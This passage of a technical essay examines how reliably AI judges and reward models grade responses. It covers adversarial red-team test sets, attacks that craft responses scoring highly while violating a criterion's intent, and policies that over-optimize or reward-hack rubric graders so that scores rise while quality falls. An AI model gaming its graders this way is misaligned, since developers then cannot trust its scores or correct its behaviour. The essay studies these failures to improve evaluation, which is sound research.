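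That evidence is fairly strong, because the labels depend little on the choice of judges. A panel of five other models had labelled four of the collections for an earlier release. Where both panels reached a majority, they chose the same label for 97.6% of the requests, and kappa between them was 0.922 even on CySecBench, where they disagreed most. However, Young and Moody had no human labels to check the models' labels against.

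Safety filters can also remove triggers from a calibration sample before the judge sees them. The service that hosted one of the five judges blocked 123 requests, apparently because they were explicitly harmful, and 115 of these came from AdvBench. The kappa of 0.910 therefore excludes 22% of AdvBench. If this happened while calibrating a safety criterion, the developer would lose some of the clearest triggers and might not notice.

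### A panel that sees only failures

In AdversaBench, three judges decided whether each response had failed, and a fourth model settled any split. Khandelwal chose a weak target, Llama 3.1 8B, to make failures common. The system revised each prompt until the judges confirmed a failure or it reached the limit of five attempts. The judges' verdicts therefore partly determined which responses were used to measure the reliability of those verdicts.

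Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.11. These percentages are consistent with a pilot run of 30 prompts. The verdict counts for all 45 prompts imply agreement of 87% to 91% and kappas between −0.03 and −0.07, which lead to the same conclusion. The three judges passed one, three and three responses, and the panel split on seven, so each pass came from a single judge and agreement on the rare verdict was again zero.

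Khandelwal recommends looking at how often the judges split in each category. They split on none of the 15 reasoning prompts, two of the 15 on tool use, and five of the 15 on following instructions. These counts are more useful than kappa because they show where the requirements are hard to apply. But all 15 reasoning answers were wrong, and three judges that fail everything would also have agreed on them, so the unanimity there doesn't show that the judges are reliable on reasoning.

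### High scores for responses that violate a criterion

Judges can agree about ordinary responses and still give high scores to responses that violate the intent of a criterion. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured agreement and this weakness separately for six methods of generating rubrics. For agreement, three judges scored ordinary pairs of responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion. To measure the weakness, a language model made 500 attempts per criterion to write a response that would score highly while violating the criterion's intent. One judge scored the attempts, and another model, the verifier, checked whether the high-scoring ones really were violations. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and that the verifier confirmed as violations. If the verifier makes no mistakes:

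fool rate = share of attempts that are violations × chance that the judge gives a violation at least 7

Some attempts may not be violations, so the judge's miss rate on violations is at least as high as the fool rate. A fool rate of 46.4% therefore means the judge's sensitivity to these violations is at most 53.6%. If only 60% of the attempts were violations, its sensitivity would be about 23%.

| Method | Agreement (alpha) | Fool rate |
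|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before rewriting | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |

AgentEval had the highest agreement and the second-lowest fool rate, after Auto-Rubric. Inverse CAI shows more clearly that high agreement doesn't guarantee a low fool rate, because it had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate. On HH-RLHF, one of the four datasets, Inverse CAI and AgentEval had almost the same agreement (alpha of 0.805 and 0.811), and repeated runs of the judge were about equally stable, but Inverse CAI's fool rate was 68.7% and AgentEval's was 29.5%. A developer who looked only at agreement and stability would have considered the two rubrics equally good.

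A low fool rate needs the same caution as low variance. On the dataset where Roy and colleagues measured fool rates, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, which they suggest gave the attacking model few opportunities. More specific criteria gave it a clearer target. So some of the difference between rubrics may come from how easy they were to attack rather than how well the judge would recognize a violation.

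This problem is smaller when comparing two versions of the same rubric. Roy and colleagues had a model rewrite the PReMISE criteria, for example by limiting when a criterion applies or what can earn a high score. They accepted a rewrite only if, on separate development data, the fool rate fell and agreement did not. The fool rate then fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha moved only from 0.531 to 0.519. Accuracy in predicting which response people preferred also barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%. Alpha and accuracy were both measured on ordinary responses, and neither would have revealed the improvement. When the researchers dropped the condition on agreement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and alpha fell to 0.488, so the most robust of the three versions had the lowest agreement.

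The absolute rates are less certain than the difference. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses and judged, by majority vote, that six of the 22 the verifier had called violations were good. The verifier also missed three of the 19 real violations. If these error rates held throughout, the fool rates before and after rewriting would be roughly 40% and 31%. Only one judge scored the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the whole panel would have been fooled. Roy and colleagues also exclude safety requirements that should override user preferences, which would include the dose criterion.

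### Rare conversations in deployment

OpenAI reports that in a given week in October 2025, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thoughts or plans, the figures were 0.15% and 0.05%, and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT they were 0.15% and 0.03%. The trigger rate therefore depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. A sample of users would contain several times as many relevant cases as a sample of messages of the same size.

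At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 500 messages has only a 5% chance of including any with signs of psychosis or mania. It would take about 2.5 million messages to find 250. Only about 1% of a judge's flags would be right, even if it detected these messages with the good judge's sensitivity of 0.98 and false alarm rate of 0.01. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease affects one person in 10,000.

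For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Even then, the judge would flag about twice as many messages as show these signs, which can double an estimate of how common they are. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. A red-team set with 25 harmless answers is far too small to show this, so the developer needs a large sample of ordinary messages as well as a sample with many triggers.

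In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI measured how often responses were safe in conversations that emulate high-risk situations, then checked whether the new safeguards made ordinary conversations worse. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the safeguards. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because a rare unnecessary warning would hardly affect average preferences.

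The safeguards described in the same account rely on short summaries of earlier conversations, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance over more than 4,000 evaluations. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least 93% of them were 5. The summaries may well be that good, but the score doesn't show that the grader would have noticed an irrelevant summary unless the evaluations included some.

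### Agreement on mental-health responses

For its 2025 tests, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental-health situations. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That is far below the 98% agreement in the dose example, but these responses were much harder to judge. Testers had selected the conversations because they were likely to lead to bad responses. In a random sample of traffic, the same clinicians would probably agree far more often, because most responses would be plainly acceptable.

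How far this agreement exceeds chance depends on how many responses the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half undesirable, agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. In either case, clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the responses, so an automated score of 92% on similar conversations can't be precise to within a few points as an estimate of the score clinicians would give.

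Overall agreement can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots each answer 16 messages adapted from published descriptions of patients with psychosis. Two people applied seven yes/no criteria to the 64 responses, with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. A majority vote of three model judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with their final verdicts, but its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for whether a response embellished a delusion to 0.97 for whether it failed to suggest professional help. Gemini, the best single judge, reached 1.00 on the professional help criterion.

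Reese and colleagues think embellishment scored poorly because it is more abstract. That is plausible, but rarity could also contribute. If five of the 64 responses embellished a delusion, and the judges found two of them and raised three false alarms, the judges would match the human verdicts on 91% of responses, but kappa would be only about 0.35. If the two verdicts were equally common, a kappa of 0.34 would mean agreement on only 67% of responses.

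The study shows that a small, targeted sample can reveal problems with individual criteria, but all 16 messages came from people with psychosis, so it had no ordinary messages for comparison. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and their consensus is a weaker standard than independent clinical judgment.

### Saturated safety tests

Red-team prompts don't guarantee a high trigger rate, because the model may respond well to them. AdversaBench's weak target failed on every starting prompt, but strong models can pass nearly every item in an older safety test. In its 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of requests for disallowed content. It called the test "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for detecting small improvements.

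OpenAI replaced an earlier test set with harder conversations based on real use. It built the new tests around cases in which existing models did not yet respond ideally, according to its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 and its August update both give saturation as the reason for the change. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists new, more difficult tests of the model's safeguards.

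A developer who judged criteria only by their variance on the saturated test might have deleted them. OpenAI kept the categories of disallowed content and changed the sample, which made the models' weaknesses visible again. At least some of those criteria were therefore untested on strong models rather than trivial. A saturated test can still help detect regressions, because a sudden drop from a near-perfect score would be a clear warning.

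Tests built from past failures can overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, at random, and a developer keeps the 100 or so that it failed. In a second run, the same model would fail about ten of those, so failures would appear to drop by 90% even though the model hadn't changed. Running the old model again on the selected prompts and using that result as the baseline removes this error. But the prompts still concentrate on the old model's weaknesses, so a new model with different weaknesses may look better than it is.

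A test can also saturate because nearly every attempt at a harmful task succeeds. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a version of the model without the usual refusals could run online influence campaigns. The model's score was within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared to be saturated and measured performance in simulation. A saturated result like this shows that the model can do the task in the test, but not how much more it could do.

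### Whether red-team results carry over

Red-team responses may differ from violations that occur naturally, so judges who agree on red-team responses might not agree on natural violations. A similar objection applies to red-team tests of the models themselves. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi is less concerned about adversarial prompts than about typical performance, arguing that it matters little if users can provoke a hateful statement when such statements are rare in practice. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent those in average traffic.

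The objection is serious for judges. A judge's sensitivity to a given kind of trigger doesn't depend on how common triggers are, but its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of kinds. Suppose a judge catches 99% of blatant dangerous doses and 40% of misplaced decimal points. If 80% of the dangerous answers in a red-team set are blatant, its sensitivity there is 87%. If 80% of those in ordinary use are misplaced decimal points, its sensitivity falls to 52%. The red-team figure can also be too low. PReMISE's attacking model tried to disguise its violations, so a judge might do better on natural ones. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of fault are common in each setting can't treat the red-team figure as either an upper or a lower limit on sensitivity in ordinary use.

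There is some indirect evidence on how far results carry over. OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version on hard test conversations and estimated the change in real use:

| Area | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
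| Emotional reliance | 50%, 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The hard tests correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas, but in two of them the improvement was much larger on the test than in use. These figures measure the model's failures, not the judge's accuracy. Automated grading also produced the test scores, so a judge with the same blind spot in both settings could make the results look more consistent than they are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes forecasts from simulated deployment, which is another way to connect tests with real use.

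Khandelwal gave 15 of the successful prompts to a larger model, and a preliminary review found that many still caused failures. This suggests that the weaknesses weren't unique to the small model, but the prompts were adversarial. Reese and colleagues came closer to studying natural violations, because they chose risky messages but didn't push the chatbots to respond badly.

Red-team data are better at revealing a weakness in a judge than at ruling one out. If a judge passes an answer that recommends a lethal dose, it has missed a dangerous answer, wherever the answer came from. If it flags every dangerous answer in a red-team set, the developer still has to test it on dangerous answers from deployment, which are hard to collect. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania and one response in ten to such messages is bad, finding 250 bad responses would mean checking 25 million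 messages. Using the judge to narrow the search would leave out the violations it doesn't recognize, which are the ones the test is meant to find. A developer can avoid the search by planting known faults in ordinary answers, though planted faults may also differ from natural ones.

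## Reward models that agree until the distribution shifts

A model trained on a judge's grades learns to write whatever scores well. A judge calibrated on the untrained model's answers may therefore be grading very different answers a few hundred training steps later.

Most research on this problem concerns reward models, which are neural networks that score the overall quality of a response with a single number. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred. In the standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

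chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores, r, to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The developer can then have a language model write several responses and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. The developer can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

An ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in their random seeds or training samples. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, uses the mean of the models' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. A developer might subtract the standard deviation from the mean, or discard responses whose scores vary widely. The scores should be close where all the models had enough training data and diverge where they have to extrapolate. The standard deviation is analogous to disagreement between judges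 about one response, so a small one looks like a sign of confidence.

### A feature missing from the training data

Suppose the true reward for a medical answer depends on how clear it is, x₁, and how far its dose exceeds the safe limit, x₂:

true reward = x₁ − 3x₂

No answer in the training data exceeds the limit, so x₂ is always 0. Each member of the ensemble predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as λ(w₁² + w₂²), to prevent overfitting. During training, w₂ affects only this penalty, which is smallest when w₂ is 0, so every member ends up with w₂ = 0 whatever its starting weights were. If the penalty is light, w₁ ends up close to 1.

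Without the penalty, nothing in training changes w₂, so each member keeps its random starting value. The table shows five members that start at −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.3:

| Answer | True reward | Scores with the penalty | Scores without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, safe dose (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Clear, excessive dose (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1) | −2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.7, 2.3 |

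On the dangerous answer, the penalized members agree perfectly on a score that is wrong by 3. The other members are no more accurate on average, with a mean of 1.1, but their standard deviation of 0.97 shows that the score is unreliable. Subtracting it from the mean gives the dangerous answer 0.13, well below the safe answer's 1, while the penalized ensemble scores the two answers equally. But on a calibration sample without excessive doses, the members of each ensemble agree perfectly, so the developer can't tell which kind of ensemble they have.

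The penalty does harm here because it pulls every member towards the same point. The ensembles in RewardUQ instead penalize each member's distance from its own random start, which preserves their differences. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for doing something similar. They show that for linear models with normally distributed noise, pulling each member towards its own random draw and adding noise to its training targets produces exactly the uncertainty given by Bayes' rule. In the example, w₂ would remain as uncertain as it was before training. They also point out that an ordinary ensemble that has seen only zero rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere.

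Random starts don't help if the members all ignore the feature. Khan and Šiljak (2026) found this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with three networks that predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. On a slippery floor, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement between the networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks hardly used information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so the new floor didn't make their predictions diverge. Comparing their predictions with what happened next did reveal the change. The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges that all overlook decimal points, although the networks in this study are not reward models.

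### Over-optimization and shared errors

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated a language model optimizing an imperfect reward model, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. As optimization continued, the true reward rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimization. In 2023, Coste and colleagues, also using synthetic preference labels, argued that ensembles of reward models effectively mitigate the problem.

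Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

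The models agreed much less about the responses that optimization favoured. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarization and the dialogue task. This is a demanding test, because a small difference in scores can change the winner. But the models' rankings of sampled summaries also became less similar during reinforcement learning, especially when the language model was only weakly constrained to stay close to its starting point. Disagreement was a warning sign in these cases, as it is in the example without the penalty.

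Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave the best results. With the largest reward models and best-of-n selection, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single models.

However, all the members shared some errors. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when each of three members did so alone. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

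Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can expose such errors. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error c that all J judges share and an independent error u of its own. Then:

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

An error that every judge shares doesn't affect how much they disagree. The scores can't reveal any pattern of shared error, because adding that pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. The same scores are therefore equally consistent with an excellent answer and with a bad one that every judge overrates. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a human label, or an assumption about the errors.

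Shared errors do more harm when a developer searches for high scores. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score of the highest-scoring of K responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v is the error variance of the average. Suppose each judge has an error variance of 1, half of it shared. With 32 responses, the bound is 2.63 for one judge and 2.08 for four, and adding more judges can't lower it below 1.86. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a related theorem that when an ensemble shares a bias, training converges to the policy that suits the biased average reward.

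Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small language model. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five evaluation models gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13. Correct answers were too rare for a precise comparison, but the result gives little reason to expect the penalty to help much.

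### Tests on shifted data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same broad quality. Their main subject is training on labels from a weaker model, but they also trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters directly on the datasets' own labels. The table shows how often these models ranked a pair of responses correctly:

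| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 has the highest accuracy on its own data and the lowest on Anthropic Helpful, where it is almost 12 points below the model trained for that dataset. Across two model families and six datasets, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. The standard deviation over three training seeds was at most 0.8 points, so a developer who retrained the model would have seen stable results on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This shows that reproducible accuracy is no evidence of transfer. The standard deviation doesn't measure ensemble spread, however, because models with equal accuracy can misrank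 different pairs.

Some of the loss may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. The datasets differ in who or what labelled them, and preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Shifted data can also be easier. A Llama model trained on RAIL, a dataset about responsible AI, ranked 96.5% of pairs correctly in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF ranked 89.3% correctly.

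Two kinds of reward model can also look equally good until the data change. An explicit reward model scores a response using an added output layer, while an implicit one computes the score from the probability that a language model assigns to the response. In a mathematics comparison from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the explicit model was 97.9% accurate in distribution and the implicit model was 97.2% accurate. After a shift in the tokens used in the responses, accuracy fell to 91.8% for the explicit model and 51.5% for the implicit one, which is about chance. After a change of domain, both were close to chance, at 56.3% and 51.7%.

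Benchmarks become outdated in a similar way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on its predecessor. The new benchmark is deliberately harder, so the drop isn't due to distribution shift alone.

Uncertainty estimates still have some value. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and similar methods generally picked out more reliable scores than random selection did, although their performance varied between datasets and measures. When RewardUQ trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, no method was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. It therefore makes sense to check responses whose scores have a large spread, without assuming that the rest are reliable.

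### Low reward variance slows training

Training also depends on how much the scores differ between responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy, the language model in training, would write to one prompt. This is the between-response variance for a single prompt. They prove that the time the expected reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

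(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, under the initial policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so it changes the policy slowly when the scores are almost equal.

Low variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. To prove this, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models, each giving a high score to just one response and the same low score to all others. A policy that almost never writes a reward model's high-scoring response gets nearly constant scores from it and learns very slowly, while a policy that sometimes writes that response can learn quickly from the same reward model. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible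 response. In experiments with real language models, the reward model that produced the largest improvement also depended on the starting policy.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using different rewards. They treated a high-quality reward model as the true reward and created one of the training rewards by shrinking the differences between its scores without changing their order. This compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.111. Training with it improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models that had higher variance. Across the rewards tested, the improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

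High variance is not a sign of quality either. One public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when policies were trained on imperfect reward models instead of the true reward.

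Suppose the dose criterion were the only reward and the judge were always right. If half of the answers to each prompt were dangerous instead of 1%, the variance would be about 25 times as large and the theorem's minimum time about a third as long, other things being equal. But the variance is calculated separately for each prompt. If one prompt in 100 always produced a dangerous dose and the others never did, the overall trigger rate would still be 1%, but the variance would be zero on every prompt. The criterion would then provide no training signal, even though it correctly identified every dangerous answer.

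### From an overall score to single criteria

The argument about shared errors also applies to single criteria, whose variance depends on the policy too. But the example with two features understates how well language-model judges can do. A reward model has to learn from its data that excessive doses are bad, whereas a judge is given the criterion in words and may have learned about safe doses in its own training. It can therefore recognize a dangerous dose even if the calibration sample contains none. The example better describes methods that learn criterion weights from a calibration sample, because the sample can't determine the weight of a criterion that never varied in it.

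When one criterion is constant, the other criteria can still change the policy, whereas a nearly constant overall score slows all learning. Those changes can make the constant criterion start to vary. If a rubric rewards specific advice, answers that name a dose will become more common, and some of the doses may be dangerous. A criterion that varies can also become constant, as happened with the factual summaries that contained fewer numbers. A model that stops mentioning doses will satisfy the dose criterion every time, even when patients need to know how much to take.

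A yes/no criterion also limits how much a policy can gain from it, because it gives no further reward once an answer meets it. Reward models, by contrast, kept giving higher scores to summaries as they got longer. A rubric's total score is easier to exploit than a single criterion because it adds up many criteria.

### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the over-optimization pattern in training with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions,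 the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

From step 400 to step 600, the average reward on the medical training questions was 98%, so most criteria must have had nearly constant verdicts. A developer could easily have taken them for trivial or fully learned. On the separate benchmark over the same steps, about 40% of all criteria were accepted by the training judge but rejected by the stronger judge. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a fixed bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

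Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. At the 50% setting, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science, though scores still declined after their peak. Dropout adds the most noise to the training signal for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion, such as an otherwise excellent answer with a dangerous dose, so it could weaken the signal from a rare safety criterion.

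Adding up the criteria can cause harm even when each verdict is correct. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a smaller model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on held-out criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two other judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. However, both judges preferred the trained models in dialogue and writing.

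The researchers had predicted the problem by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn any credit for that group, the model recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. So it isn't enough for the dose criterion to detect a dangerous dose if an answer can earn back the lost points with harmless advice.

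The judges also disagreed more as the policy changed. On about a quarter of the physician-written criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers from the untrained model that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training, that share rose to nearly half. Calibrating on the untrained model's answers would therefore have greatly overstated the two judges' agreement on the trained model's answers.

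## Experiments that weight or remove criteria by their variance

Training changes the policy, and weights that someone fixed beforehand can't follow it. Several recent methods therefore recalculate each criterion's weight from the latest rollouts. Most build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several rollouts for one prompt and compares them only with each other. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give each rollout i a reward Rᵢ and then calculate its advantage:

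advantage = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all 16 rollouts in a group meet the dose criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward and to the mean, so it cancels out of every advantage. A criterion that all 16 fail cancels too, and the policy can't learn from it until at least one rollout meets it. In Yazdani and colleagues' groups of eight rollouts, between 52.3% and 80.5% of the criteria got the same verdict on every rollout, depending on the dataset and the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum, ignoring such a criterion in that group doesn't change the advantages. A developer does harm by ignoring it in later groups too, or by giving it too little weight when it does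 vary.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels a criterion's weight when no other criterion varies within the group. Suppose one of the 16 rollouts recommends a dangerous dose and all of them score the same on everything else. Its advantage is −3.87 and that of each of the others is +0.26, whether the dose criterion has a weight of 1 or 100. Other criteria usually do vary, and then the weight matters. Dividing by the standard deviation would also undo the compression of rewards that slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

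### DIVA and POW3R

Yazdani and colleagues describe two weighting rules from other teams and use both as baselines. DIVA, by Jonathan Cook and colleagues, weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts across the group of rollouts. The variance is 0.059 (1/16 × 15/16) for a criterion that one rollout in 16 violates and 0.25 for one that half of them violate, so the first criterion gets 23% of the second's weight.

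POW3R, by Utkarsh Tyagi and colleagues, starts from the weights that people gave the criteria and multiplies each by:

multiplier = (1 − λ) + λ × (standard deviation of the criterion / average standard deviation in its category)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly variation affects a criterion's weight, and fixed bounds limit the multiplier. Even when λ is 1 and the bounds have no effect, a criterion violated in one of 16 rollouts gets 48% of the weight of a criterion violated in half of them, because a standard deviation falls more slowly than a variance.

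To see what this does to training, suppose a rubric has two criteria, the dose criterion and "ends with a short summary". Eight of the 16 rollouts end with a summary, and one of those eight also recommends a dangerous dose. The table shows the advantage of the dangerous answer:

| Rule | Advantage if people weight both criteria equally | Advantage if people give the dose five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
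| Fixed weights | −0.88 | −3.54 |
| POW3R, λ = 1, no bounds | +0.10 | −2.66 |
| DIVA | +0.57 | +0.57 |

With DIVA, training makes the dangerous answer more likely, because the answer gains more from the summary than it loses for the dose. DIVA ignores the human weights, so they can't prevent this. With POW3R, a heavy human weight on the dose criterion keeps that answer's advantage negative. A developer could also put safety criteria in their own category. POW3R scores each category separately and then averages the categories, so variation can shift weight only between criteria in the same category.

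Even without these rules, a criterion that is rarely violated has less influence on the reward. A criterion with weight w and variance V contributes w²V to the variance of the reward if its verdicts are independent of the others. With equal fixed weights, a criterion violated in one of 16 rollouts contributes 23% as much as one violated in half of them. DIVA makes the weight proportional to V, so the contribution becomes proportional to V³ and the 23% falls to 1.3%.

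POW3R also handles rare faults poorly, because it updates its multipliers after each pass through the training data. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous dose, 92% of independent groups of eight answers have none, and each of those groups pulls the multiplier towards its lower limit. By the time a dangerous dose appears, that limit largely determines how much the criterion counts.

Variance weighting also gives more weight to criteria with noisy verdicts. Suppose a trivial criterion should always get the verdict "met", but the judge returns the wrong verdict 20% of the time. Its variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so DIVA gives it almost three times the weight of a dose criterion with one correctly judged violation in 16. Yazdani and colleagues tested the effect of noise by corrupting verdicts on 30% of the criteria at a level of 0.2 and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean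 verdicts. On medical questions, the similarity was 49.7% for an unweighted count of the criteria met, 44.1% for POW3R and 38.8% for DIVA. The order was the same on the other three datasets. The clean reference was an unweighted count, which favours that method, but DIVA's similarity to it was still 94.9% without noise.

In training, the differences were smaller. On average, the policies earned 73.8% of the available points with fixed weights, 74.7% with POW3R and 73.1% with DIVA. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition once, so a gap of less than one percentage point could be due to chance.

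### Less weight for criteria the policy already meets

DIVA treats a criterion that nearly every rollout meets in the same way as one that nearly every rollout fails. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, raise the weight of the second kind and lower that of the first. Their judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The saturation, P, is the average score on a criterion divided by 10, with high-reward rollouts counting for more. The new weight is proportional to:

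original weight × (1 − P + ε)²

Suppose 15 rollouts score 10 on the dose criterion and one scores 0. If all rollouts count equally, 1 − P is 1/16, compared with 1/2 for a criterion on which half the rollouts score 0. Squaring these values gives the dose criterion 1/64 of the other criterion's weight, a much larger reduction than DIVA's.

The argument against fixed weights is that they keep rewarding what the policy already does well. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a prompt required a role-play in the first person, and fixed weights favoured a polished answer that wasn't in the first person. Their method corrected this by giving the requirement more weight, because most rollouts failed it. The method gives less weight to a fault that most rollouts avoid.

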